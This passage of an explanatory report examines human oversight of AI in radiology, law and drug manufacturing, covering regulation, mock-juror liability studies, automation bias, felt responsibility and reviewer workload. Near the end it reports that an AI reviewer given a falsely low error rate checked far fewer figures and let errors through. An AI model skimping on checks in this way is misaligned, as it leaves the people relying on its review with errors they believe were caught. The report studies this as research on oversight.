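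Article 14 will probably affect radiologists more than lawyers or pharmaceutical testers. The list of sensitive uses includes AI that helps judges research and apply the law, but not a private lawyer's research tool or a camera that inspects tablets.

Htin objects that laws of this kind require a human to be present without ensuring that the human is capable of oversight. This is slightly overstated, because Articles 14 and 26 do require understanding, training and authority. But neither sets a minimum time for each decision or requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches. Being "aware" of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, because many trained doctors still follow wrong advice. Chiodo and colleagues add that the law does not distinguish between the very different arrangements that count as human-in-the-loop, so a person who can only stop the machine may satisfy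 it as well as one who shapes the result.

### Human oversight in the draft Annex 22

For drug makers, the draft Annex 22 treats the person who uses AI as a part of the process that needs testing, just like the software. According to ECA's *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?*, a company whose staff make decisions with a model's help would have to:

- write down what the operator is responsible for
- monitor the operator's training and consistent performance, as for any manual process
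- keep records of how the decisions were made
- have people review every output, if the process is critical enough or the model has had too little testing

The draft applies these provisions where a company has tested the model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision. Human review then replaces some of the testing, which is reasonable only if the reviewer catches errors. The requirement to monitor operators' performance is therefore the most useful of the four. A factory could meet it by inserting known errors and checking whether its reviewers catch them.

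Under another provision, a company should, where appropriate, have the system record a confidence score for each result and mark a case as undecided when the score is too low. The operator then knows which cases the model could not settle, although the model may still be wrong about others despite high scores.

None of this is binding yet, and Scilife notes that no adoption date has been confirmed. The European Medicines Agency is also reconsidering the proposed exclusion of generative AI from critical uses, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. If it relaxes the exclusion, human review will matter more, because generative AI can produce different outputs from the same prompt, which makes advance testing less conclusive.

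### How mock jurors judge radiologists

The psychologist Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to act as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits, as Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes. In one case a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. In the brain case, the share who sided with the patient was:

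| What participants learned | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |
| AI also missed it, and its error rate | About 33% |

The radiologist missed the bleeding in every version, but participants were much more likely to hold the radiologist liable when the AI had found it. When the AI had missed it too, they were slightly less likely to do so than in the version without AI, though that six-point difference could be chance.

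The error rate in the last row was the false omission rate, the share of scans called normal by the AI that do show a problem. Bernstein thinks people tend to see AI as magic and are more sympathetic to radiologists once they know it makes mistakes. Participants may also have taken the AI's miss as a sign that the bleeding was hard to see. Participants who heard that an AI's alarms are sometimes false had a better reason to change their minds. In the earlier mammogram example, about three in four flagged women were healthy, so a radiologist who rejected a flag would usually have been right, but a jury sees only the case that went wrong.

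The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a second experiment, in which 282 participants read about the same kind of brain scan. The AI again raised a correct alarm. Depending on the version, the radiologist examined the scan either once, after seeing the alarm, or twice, before and after seeing it. In both versions the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleeding, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage after treatment with a blood-thinning drug.

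After hearing about a single reading, 106 of 142 participants (75%) thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after hearing about a double reading. The difference is 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 11 to 33). Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says jurors were "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, but these counts give 41%. The double-reading figure is close to the 56% for radiologists without AI in the first experiment, so reading twice may remove most of the extra blame. Whether reading twice also helps when the AI misses the problem is unknown (AJMC, 2026).

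Reading twice may protect the radiologist from blame more than it protects the patient from errors. In the small mammography experiment described earlier, radiologists who gave their own opinion first still switched to the AI's wrong rating about a third of the time. The two juror experiments measured only blame, so they can't show whether reading twice prevents errors.

Participants in these studies also judged a short written case without hearing expert witnesses or discussing it with other jurors. Most malpractice cases settle out of court, but jurors' attitudes still matter because both sides settle partly based on what they expect a jury would do.

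### When the AI recommends a treatment

Tacconelli and colleagues tested a different kind of decision, the choice of a chemotherapy dose. Their participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose dose harmed her. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and her doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. The study repeated an American experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) and added German adults and 248 German doctors. Germany has no lay juries in such cases, and its courts usually rely on a medical expert they appoint, so the doctors stood in for those experts. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

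| AI's advice and the doctor's response | US adults | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Different dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Different dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for one of the German doctors' ratings, which must be a misprint for 6.07.)

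In all three groups, a doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose, and so departed from both the AI and ordinary practice, was rated less reasonable than one who accepted it. When the AI recommended a different dose, accepting or rejecting the advice made no clear difference to the rating. The AI's recommendation seems to have protected the doctor who followed it about as much as ordinary practice would. If only ordinary practice had mattered, the doctor who rejected this advice and gave the standard dose should have been rated more reasonable.

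The differences are small, and every average is above the midpoint of the scale. The data date from 2023 and 2024. The study had no version without AI, so it can't show whether using AI makes doctors more or less likely to lose a lawsuit. But its results fit Bernstein and colleagues' finding that disagreeing with AI is the riskier choice for a doctor if harm follows.

This gives doctors a reason to agree with the AI even when they think it is wrong. Grayson Baird, who worked on both juror studies, told Penn State that patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests. In the mammogram example, a radiologist who was too afraid to reject any flag would call back all 149 healthy women the software had flagged.

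### Dividing responsibility between a person and an AI

A radiologist who makes a mistake with a colleague can share the blame. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, tested whether people divide blame in the same way when the colleague is an AI. In four experiments, about 1,800 participants read about a team of two that made a mistake in handling bank loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The first member was always human, and the second was either a human or an AI. The story did not indicate which of them was at fault. Participants rated the first member's share of the responsibility from 0 (none) to 100 (all), with 50 meaning an equal split.

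| Who judged, and the mistake | Beside a human colleague | Beside an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined being the person, discrimination | 41 | 48 |
| Observer, falsified finances | 51 | 65 |
| Observer, filing error | 54 | 65 |
| Imagined being the person, excessive loans | 48 | 59 |
| Observer, discrimination | 55 | 64 |
| Imagined being the person, discrimination (repeat) | 45 | 56 |

Participants always assigned a person more responsibility when that person was paired with an AI, even when they were that person. The amount of harm made no significant difference. The AI still received at least a third of the responsibility in every case.

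Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to people seeing AI as less free to choose its actions. In the experiment that tested this, perceived freedom accounted for slightly less than half of the effect. However, participants rated freedom after dividing responsibility, so some may have been justifying an answer they had already given.

The experiments were not preregistered, meaning the researchers did not publicly commit to their analysis in advance. They also concerned imaginary bank employees who had not signed anything, and a professional's signature might increase the human's share of the blame further. If the results carry over to screening, a hospital that replaces one of its two readers with AI may leave the remaining radiologist with more of the blame for the same mistake, because there is no longer a colleague to share it.

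### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave the best-known account of this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. Control over such a system is spread among designers, managers and software, but people still think of responsibility as belonging to one person who was in control, so they blame the operator, who is nearest to the failure.

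Htin's example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software did not classify her correctly. Uber settled with her family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver had been streaming a television show, which Htin sees as a predictable result of asking someone to watch a machine that rarely needs intervention.

This case supports Elish only in part. The National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, so the driver did have some control. The Board also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to grow complacent, but only the driver faced a criminal charge.

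Chiodo and colleagues also cite Ben Green, who researches algorithms and public policy. Green argues that human oversight of government algorithms can make flawed systems look legitimate and shield agencies and vendors from accountability. If he is right, adding a human can do harm even when that person makes no mistakes, because it removes the pressure to fix the software.

Bernstein and colleagues' results fit the theory fairly well. When the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleeding, half the participants sided against the radiologist, and the AI's failure hardly helped the radiologist's case. But participants could hold only the radiologist liable, not the AI's maker, so the experiment doesn't show that they thought the maker was blameless.

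### Why have a named signatory at all?

The reply to Elish is that somebody has to have a reason to take care. If nobody in particular answers for a brief, each person can assume, as the Illinois partner did, that someone else will check the citations. A signature prevents this by naming one person as responsible in advance. An injured patient or client also then knows whom to ask for an explanation.

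This reply works only if more care would make an error less likely. The value of taking care to the person who signs is roughly:

**penalty for an error × reduction in the chance of an error**

Suppose a few extra minutes with a scan would lower the chance of a serious miss from one in 500 to one in 1,000, and a miss would cost the radiologist $200,000 in money and reputation. The extra minutes are then worth $200 (200,000 × 0.001), which is a strong reason to spend them. If the tumour is invisible on the scan, the extra minutes do not reduce the chance of an error, so they are worth $0 however large the penalty is. A harsher penalty can then only push the radiologist to order more tests for everyone or leave the profession.

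Elish and her critics can therefore both be right about different tasks. A lawyer who can look up a citation in minutes should answer for a false one. For an error that the signatory could not have found, it makes more sense to blame whoever could have prevented it. Htin takes this idea from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued that liability should fall on the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. If a program often misses tumours behind the heart, its maker can discover this with one study, whereas thousands of radiologists would have to discover it one patient at a time. Sometimes, though, the hospital can prevent the harm at a lower cost than the maker, because only the hospital knows that its new scanner produces darker images than the ones the maker tested.

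Giving the person more influence makes it fairer to hold them responsible, but Chiodo and colleagues warn of a trade-off. The more often a person and an AI pass the work back and forth, the harder it becomes to explain afterwards how the result came about. A lawyer who has revised a brief through 30 exchanges with a model has clearly shaped it, but may not be able to say where a wrong argument entered. Saving the exchanges would help, but someone would still have to read them to find the error.

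### When it is fair to ask for a signature

It is fair to hold someone to their signature only if they could have refused to sign. A Qualified Person has the clearest authority to refuse, because the company can't sell the batch without the certificate. A junior lawyer whose boss wants to file in an hour formally has the same right but may fear for their job. The person also needs a useful alternative to signing. A radiologist who distrusts an X-ray needs to be able to order another scan, because otherwise they can only sign or leave the patient without a report.

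The person also needs **time** to do the check that their signature implies. A lawyer who spends ten minutes on each cited decision can read 12 in two hours. If the brief cites 40 and the firm allows two hours, the lawyer will certify an inquiry that the firm has made impossible. The firm should allow more time, cut the citations or accept the blame. Similarly, the hospital in the first example chose to have 60 X-rays read an hour, so it can't fairly blame only the radiologist for a miss unless careful radiologists can read accurately at that speed.

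**Information** is the hardest condition to meet when AI sorts the work. If software clears 600 of 1,000 mammograms and a radiologist reads the other 400, the radiologist can answer for those 400 but knows nothing about the rest. Whoever chose the software and its threshold can answer for the 600, and should sign a record of that decision and the evidence for it. When reading the 400, the radiologist needs to know how often the software is wrong and on which kinds of image.

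Signatories who had all three can't fairly complain that they were blamed for an error they had little power to prevent. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* could have refused to file, and could have looked up all 60 cited cases in an afternoon.

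## What makes people feel responsible for work done with AI

**Felt responsibility** is a person's sense that an outcome depends on them and is theirs to answer for. Signing a result makes a professional answerable for it, but they may still not feel responsible. The feeling matters because much of the effort in checking is invisible to others. A radiologist who glances at a scan can sign the same report as one who searches it carefully.

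People easily confuse felt responsibility with the **sense of agency**, which is the experience of causing something through one's own actions, and with **accountability**, which is being required to explain and justify one's work to someone who can impose consequences. An inspector who presses a button to reject a vial knows that she caused the rejection, but if she was applying a fixed rule, she may think whoever wrote the rule should answer for it. A senior radiologist may feel responsible when a trainee misses a tumour, even if the senior radiologist never saw the scan.

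People can also be liable for a mistake without feeling responsible for it, or the reverse. If a court sanctions a law firm for a false citation, a partner in another office may lose money over a brief they never read and feel only annoyance. A radiologist may feel guilty for years about a tumour that no careful reader could have seen, even though they are not liable for missing it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas similarly distinguished the duty to repair damage, and punishment for causing it, from the sense of responsibility, which means thinking ahead about how one's actions may affect others.

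### Autonomy and the job-characteristics model

The psychologists Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham gave the best-known account of felt responsibility at work in *Motivation through the Design of Work* (1976). They described a job by five features:

- **Skill variety:** how many different skills the job uses
- **Task identity:** whether the person completes a whole piece of work
- **Task significance:** how much the work affects other people
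- **Autonomy:** how freely the person decides when and how to do it
- **Feedback:** how clearly the work shows the person how well they did

In the model, the first three features make work feel meaningful, and feedback tells people what their work achieved. Autonomy produces what Hackman and Oldham call experienced responsibility. If someone follows detailed instructions, a bad result may be the fault of the instructions, but if they chose the approach themselves, the result depends on their own choices. Hackman and Oldham combined the five features into one score:

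**motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback**

Each feature gets a rating from 1 to 7, so the score can range from 1 to 343. Suppose a radiologist reads chest X-rays, and the hospital introduces AI in one of two ways. In one, the AI reads each X-ray first and the radiologist approves or corrects its reading. In the other, the radiologist reads first and then sees the AI's opinion. With ratings made up for illustration, the scores might be:

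| | No AI | Approves AI's reading | Reads first, then sees AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Task identity | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Task significance | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Autonomy | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Feedback | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Score** | **95** | **42** | **127** |

The score falls by more than half when the AI reads first, although the patients are just as sick and the work is just as important. It rises when the radiologist reads first, because the AI's opinion then provides quick feedback. But that opinion can be wrong, so the radiologist could also learn the AI's mistakes.

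The formula predicts motivation in general, but the relevant change for felt responsibility is the fall in autonomy from 5 to 3. The multiplication may also exaggerate the effect. Yitzhak Fried and Gerald Ferris reviewed the evidence in *The Validity of the Job Characteristics Model* (1987) and found that adding the five ratings worked at least as well. The scores would then be 27, 20 and 28, so approving the AI's readings would lower the score by about a quarter instead of more than half.

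Most of the evidence for the model comes from questionnaires in which employees rated both their jobs and their feelings, so people who liked their work may have rated everything highly. Stephen Humphrey, Jennifer Nahrgang and Frederick Morgeson pooled 259 studies of job design in 2007 and found that meaningfulness explained the benefits of a well-designed job better than experienced responsibility did. Autonomy is therefore a plausible source of felt responsibility, but a radiologist with plenty of it may still not care about a task that seems pointless.

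### How much control people feel they have

Psychologists have studied the sense of agency more closely than felt responsibility because it is easier to measure in a laboratory. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) describes two ways to measure it. Researchers can ask people how much control they felt, or ask them to estimate the time between an action and its effect, such as a key press and a beep. When people act voluntarily, they usually perceive this gap as shorter than it is, so a shorter estimate suggests a stronger sense of agency.

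Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, applied this research to autopilots. Participants in a flight simulator had to avoid a collision with another plane by choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to carry it out. The researchers then automated the choice of heading, then the choice and the setting, and finally all three steps, so that participants only watched. The more steps the computer took over, the less participants felt that they had caused the manoeuvre. Their time estimates showed the same decline.

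Automation doesn't always make people feel less in control. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) looked for the point at which people stop feeling in control. In each of two experiments, 30 people used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar. The computer secretly reduced the distance between the cursor and the centre by a set percentage. After each trial, participants rated their control over the cursor from 1 to 7.

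Participants felt more in control with 33% automation than with full manual control. Their ratings at 66%, 80%, 85% and 90% did not differ clearly from those for manual control, and they felt less in control only at 95% and 100%. Ueda and colleagues suggest that people compare what they expect their movements to do with what they see. Modest help makes the result look like a good version of their own work, but at 95% the cursor stays on target even when their hand has clearly strayed.

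Participants in Ueda and colleagues' experiment felt as much in control of a cursor when a computer removed 90% of their error as when it removed none. The task lasted only 17 seconds and they moved the joystick throughout, so the result doesn't show that AI can take over 90% of a radiologist's job without affecting how the radiologist feels about it. Ueda and colleagues say they don't know whether the same threshold applies elsewhere. The result is more useful as a warning about surveys, because a reviewer who reports feeling in control of an AI may have very little influence on the outcome.

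The number of options people have also affects their sense of agency. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes an experiment in which participants felt the most agency when they had the most options, and the least when they had only one. A lawyer who picks one of several AI-drafted arguments would therefore probably feel more in control than one who can only approve a finished brief. The paper also describes research in which both the people who gave orders and the people who received them felt less agency. If this happens in law firms and a partner tells an associate to approve an AI draft, perhaps neither will feel that the brief is theirs.

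Information can also strengthen people's sense of agency. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) analysed data from 34 people who judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. On some trials they chose the answer themselves, and on others they had to press the key the computer had chosen. The computer displayed its confidence on half of the trials, and participants' time estimates suggested a stronger sense of agency when it did. But participants couldn't reject the computer's choice, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught more of its errors. In the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well they performed with the AI. A confidence score may therefore make staff feel more in control without making them better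 reviewers.

### Accepting responsibility without paying attention

Pagliari and colleagues argue that people who lose their sense of agency may also disengage from the task and from its moral consequences. Studies of driving and factory inspection suggest that asking people whether they accept responsibility often doesn't reveal who is likely to intervene, though it should if that argument is right.

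The information-systems researcher Ryad Titah and colleagues studied what makes drivers take back control of a self-driving car. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, drivers who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware of the traffic around them. Respondents generally said they accepted responsibility for operating the car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take over if something went wrong. The study measured intentions, and drivers might behave differently in a real emergency.

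Pagliari and colleagues cite an experiment that measured behaviour instead. The car's reminders got drivers to hold the wheel and watch the road, but some still failed to stop the car from hitting an object in front of them. They had apparently stopped thinking of the driving as their job.

In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Dietlind Helene Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch found something similar in a task much closer to drug inspection. They asked 42 people to search pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, while the other half received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked, and could see that the robot usually found the defects. The pictures were blurred except where the participant pointed the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board people examined.

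People who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of the five defects that the robot missed, while people who worked with the robot found 3.3. Both groups examined almost all of each board, took about the same time, and gave similar ratings of their effort and of how responsible they felt for the task. Cymek and colleagues think that the people who worked with the robot still looked over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw.

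This result casts doubt on the idea that making staff feel responsible protects quality. The participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, or they may have felt responsible for the task as a whole but not for defects that a robot had already looked for. In either case, a manager could not have learned from the ratings, or from a log of how long each person spent on a board, that the people working beside the robot were missing more defects.

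### Having to justify one's decisions

If an organisation can't easily tell whether people feel responsible, it can instead hold them accountable and hope that they check more carefully. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students did a simulated flight task with a computer that told them when something needed their attention. The computer sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes recommended an action that the instruments showed to be wrong. The researchers told some students that they would have to explain and justify their performance afterwards.

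Students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer unreported problems and followed fewer wrong recommendations. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as response speed, did not have the same benefit. People seem to put effort into whatever they expect to have to explain. A hospital that asks its radiologists only how many scans they read per hour therefore has little reason to expect more careful checking.

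The same research group had less success with professionals. In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues gave 25 airline pilots a similar test in a flight simulator. Telling pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference. But pilots who said afterwards that they had felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors.

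This may be the most relevant experiment for radiologists and lawyers, because the pilots had trained for years and held a licence they could lose. Their results may have differed from the students' because pilots already have to answer for their flying, so another interview may add little. With only 25 pilots, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. The link between feeling accountable and checking is only a correlation, which the researchers looked for after the experiment. Careful pilots may both check more and describe themselves as accountable. Still, the two studies together suggest that accountability reduces errors mainly when people come to feel it themselves, and that a new rule may change little for professionals who already have many rules to follow.

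### When a company calls its AI an employee

Some companies now give an AI agent a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on its charts. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass quotes a manager whose company calls its agent Kevin. When something goes wrong, the manager asks why Kevin made a mistake.

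To test whether such labels affect checking, the researchers gave managers 20 minutes to review five documents with deliberate errors. The finance managers reviewed budgets and the others reviewed job descriptions. One group read that they had used an AI tool to write the documents. Another read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third read that the author was Alex, a human employee. The documents were the same in every version. The analysis covers the 813 managers who completed the experiment and passed an attention check.

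Across all these managers, the label had no significant effect on any main outcome, but it did have an effect among those whose companies already listed AI on an organisation chart. In the table, the results for the AI employee are the average for the AI tool plus the label's estimated effect.

| Managers with AI on the chart | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score for the review | 0.44 | 0.37 |
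| Errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for another reviewer | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

The paper describes the drop in the first row as 16% less error catching. But F1 measures more than the number of errors caught. It combines recall, the share of errors that the manager flagged, with precision, the share of flags that were real errors:

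**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

If a document contains 20 errors and a manager flags ten passages, seven of which are errors, recall is 35%, precision is 70% and F1 is about 0.47. F1 falls if the manager misses more errors or flags more correct passages. Managers did both under the AI-employee label, and the number of errors they caught fell by about 19%, according to the paper's rounded figures.

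Press summaries usually give 18%. BCG, the consulting firm where three of the four researchers work, uses that figure in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) and *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026). It is probably the fall in errors caught, calculated from slightly different numbers. More seriously, these summaries present the result as if it applied to all managers, as does Rogelberg's *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026). But in companies without AI on the chart, managers caught about as many errors under either label. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports on a July version of the paper that gives the 16% figure and limits the result to companies with AI on the chart.

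Limiting the finding to companies with AI on the chart makes it less certain. If 23% of the 813 managers had AI on the chart, each version of the experiment had only about 60 of them. The gap in F1 between the two kinds of company is statistically significant at the usual threshold, but the shift in responsibility is significant only at a looser one. Companies also chose whether to put AI on the chart, so something else about them could explain the result. Wiles and colleagues checked the manager's daily use of AI, the size of the firm and whether it was a technology company, and none produced the same pattern.

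The researchers think managers who asked for another reviewer were passing the problem on. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, called it "passing the buck" when he spoke to Rogelberg. The experiment's rules suggest a kinder explanation. Managers were rewarded for asking if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and penalized for asking if they had caught more. Since managers with AI on the chart caught only 30% on average under the AI-employee label, asking was usually the right choice. By the paper's own measure, their decisions to ask also matched their performance better under this label, so many of them seem to have known that they had checked less well.

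Managers who thought a human employee had written the documents caught about as many errors as those who thought they had used a tool, so delegation alone can't explain the drop in checking. HCAMag reports one explanation from Wiles, that managers assume their organisation wouldn't have assigned them a bad AI employee. Managers may therefore trust an AI employee as they would a colleague, without supervising it as they would a new colleague.

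Nyilasy and colleagues' participants assigned a person more responsibility when that person's colleague was an AI rather than a human. This seems to conflict with the drop in responsibility that Wiles and colleagues found, but their experiment compared two descriptions of an AI, as an employee and as a tool. People may hold themselves more responsible when they work with an AI than with another person, and still feel less responsible for an AI employee than for an AI tool.

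### Radiologists, lawyers and drug testers

None of the people in these experiments was responsible for a real patient, client or drug. Professionals who know that an error could kill someone probably feel more responsible than a student using a joystick, so the experiments are a poor guide to how strongly professionals feel responsible. They are more useful for identifying what weakens the feeling, though they mostly measure effects over minutes or hours. A radiologist who works with the same software for five years may develop habits that protect against its errors, or may gradually stop expecting errors.

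Some experiments resemble professional work more than others. Searching circuit boards beside a robot is very similar to inspecting vials that a machine has already sorted, and reviewing a budget from an AI employee is similar to reviewing a contract or a batch record. The flight and joystick experiments resemble professional work less because they measure control over events that follow an action almost immediately, whereas a radiologist may learn what a report led to only months later, or never. Limerick and colleagues note that the time-estimation method may not suit tasks with such long delays.

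Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina observed and interviewed radiologists at a large American hospital for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022). Three departments used AI to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and the age of children's bones. In all three, the AI often disagreed with the radiologists without giving a reason, which made them less certain. Radiologists in only one department regularly worked out why the AI might have reached a different answer and took its result into account.

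The study didn't measure how responsible radiologists felt. Radiologists in all three departments had to answer for their diagnoses but dealt with the AI very differently, so accountability alone can't explain the difference. The tasks and the software also differed between departments, so the study can't show what caused it.

Evidence about lawyers comes mostly from those who got into trouble. In the Illinois case, both the partner who had used ChatGPT and the lead lawyer described checking the citations as someone else's job. This is consistent with people feeling less responsible when more of them share a task. However, both were defending themselves against sanctions, so their statements may not reflect how they felt when they filed the brief. Lawyers who felt responsible and checked their citations don't appear in such cases.

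There is even less evidence about drug testers. The owner of Purolea placed some of the responsibility on the AI by telling inspectors that the AI agent had never mentioned process validation, but this was one person explaining a violation to a regulator. Interviews with analysts and Qualified Persons would help, especially if researchers also measured how many errors the interviewees caught, since people who feel equally responsible can perform very differently.

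Hackman and Oldham's model suggests that AI will affect the three professions differently. Lawyers usually decide how to argue a case, so a tool that hands them a finished brief takes away a lot of autonomy. Laboratory analysts have much less autonomy to lose, because they must follow a written procedure with or without AI. Feedback also differs. An opposing lawyer may expose a false citation within days, whereas a radiologist who wrongly agrees with the AI may never hear about the patient again. If the model is right, radiologists who mostly approve AI readings are at particular risk, because they lose autonomy in a job that already gives them little feedback.

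## What managers can do to keep staff responsible

Managers have more control over the conditions of the work than over how responsible staff feel. These conditions include who is accountable for each result, how long a check can take and what the reviewer sees first. Telling staff to feel responsible does little, and people who feel responsible may still miss errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines human oversight as a "deliberate" activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, including the risks that people introduce when they intervene. By that definition, a hospital doesn't have oversight just because a radiologist is on duty.

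### One named owner per result

Each result needs one person who must act on it by a set time. When two people receive the same task, each may leave it to the other. In a study of electronic alerts that told American doctors about abnormal scans, 92 alerts had no timely follow-up, and 53 of these had gone to at least two physicians, according to AuntMinnie's *Some critical alerts for imaging tests are ignored, study shows*. HealthDay reports that the odds that nobody opened an alert within two weeks were about twice as high if more than one person had received it. Alerts sent to several people may have differed in other ways, so this is not proof. But *Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures* notes that follow-up improved when the radiologist also phoned, which makes it clear who has to act.

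A single owner can be away or overloaded. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, a study of US veterans' hospitals, describes biopsy results that went to a clinician on maternity leave with nobody covering for her. Another clinician, who was covering for colleagues, received more than 200 notifications in one day and missed an abnormal result. The owner needs a named deputy, a limit on the number of items, and software that passes an item on if nobody opens it. This takes little work, mainly keeping the list of owners up to date. It fails if the owner is blamed for missed items but lacks the time or power to act on them.

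Two readers of a mammogram each have to record a decision, whereas the doctors in the alert study shared a single task that either could do. The study therefore gives only limited support to the objection that a second checker dilutes responsibility. If one reviewer catches 80% of errors, two whose misses are independent would catch 96%. If each relaxes because of the other and catches only 70%, the pair still catches 91%. The second checker adds nothing only if both fall to about 55%.

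Two checkers often miss the same errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, AI was the first reader and a radiologist was the second. The radiologists missed 45 cancers, 32 of which the AI had also missed. A manager will probably gain more by giving the second person a different task than by having them repeat the same check. For example, one lawyer can verify the citations while another looks for missing arguments, and each signs for their own part.

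### The professional's judgement before the AI's

Managers can have the software hide the AI's answer until the radiologist has entered an opinion, so that the radiologist can't copy it. The software then saves both answers and asks for a reason if the radiologist changes their mind after seeing the AI's.

*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a screening study in which two radiologists finished reading each mammogram before the AI played any part. If both judged it clear but the AI flagged it, another reader decided. This process found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, with very few extra recalls. AI can therefore help without influencing the first opinion, although this service saved no reading time. The study also did not test whether showing the AI's opinion first would have been worse. The direct evidence on having radiologists give their opinion first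 is discouraging, since those in the small mammography experiment described earlier often still switched to the AI's wrong rating.

Michael Bernstein, who ran the mock-juror studies, acknowledges in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that reading each scan twice takes longer. A quicker method is to compare the radiologist's finished report with the AI's findings and raise an alert only if they disagree. If they disagree on 5% of 1,000 scans and a second look takes a minute, rechecking takes 50 minutes, compared with almost 17 hours for every scan.

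Having staff record their own opinion before they see the AI's doesn't work if they enter "normal" as a placeholder and wait for the AI. A manager can detect this by checking whether these first opinions are less accurate than the same people's readings were before they had the AI.

### Enough time to check

A reviewer who has to check 120 AI drafts in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. An hour of breaks and phone calls cuts this to three and a half.

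Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from the theory of searching for lost objects to estimate what a reviewer finds in a given time:

**share of errors found = 1 − e^(−time spent ÷ average time needed to find an error)**

Suppose one draft in 20 contains a serious error, and a reviewer needs two minutes on average to find it. Ignoring breaks, an eight-hour day would look like this:

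| Drafts a day | Minutes for each | Errors found | Errors missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6 | 95% | 0.2 |
| 120 | 4 | 86% | 0.8 |
| 160 | 3 | 78% | 1.8 |
| 240 | 2 | 63% | 4.4 |

A manager who doubles a reviewer's daily target from 120 drafts to 240 gets twice as much work and more than five times as many missed errors. The manager sees the extra output in that month's figures but may not see the errors for years. If the reviewer used to write 60 reports a day by hand, at eight minutes each, a target of 80 drafts raises output by a third and leaves six minutes to check each draft.

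To decide how much of the saved time to spend on extra work, a manager can divide the time saved per task by the extra errors per task. In Lijo's example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per 100 tasks. It saves time overall only if correcting an error takes less than 600 minutes (18 ÷ 0.03). A wrong figure in an internal memo may take less than that to correct, but the harm from a missed cancer would outweigh the time saved.

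Human reviewers may not follow Lijo's curve, because the paper's experiment used an AI reviewer. When told that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of its true value, the AI checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People might react less strongly, but managers should still give staff an error rate measured on their own work instead of the vendor's figure.

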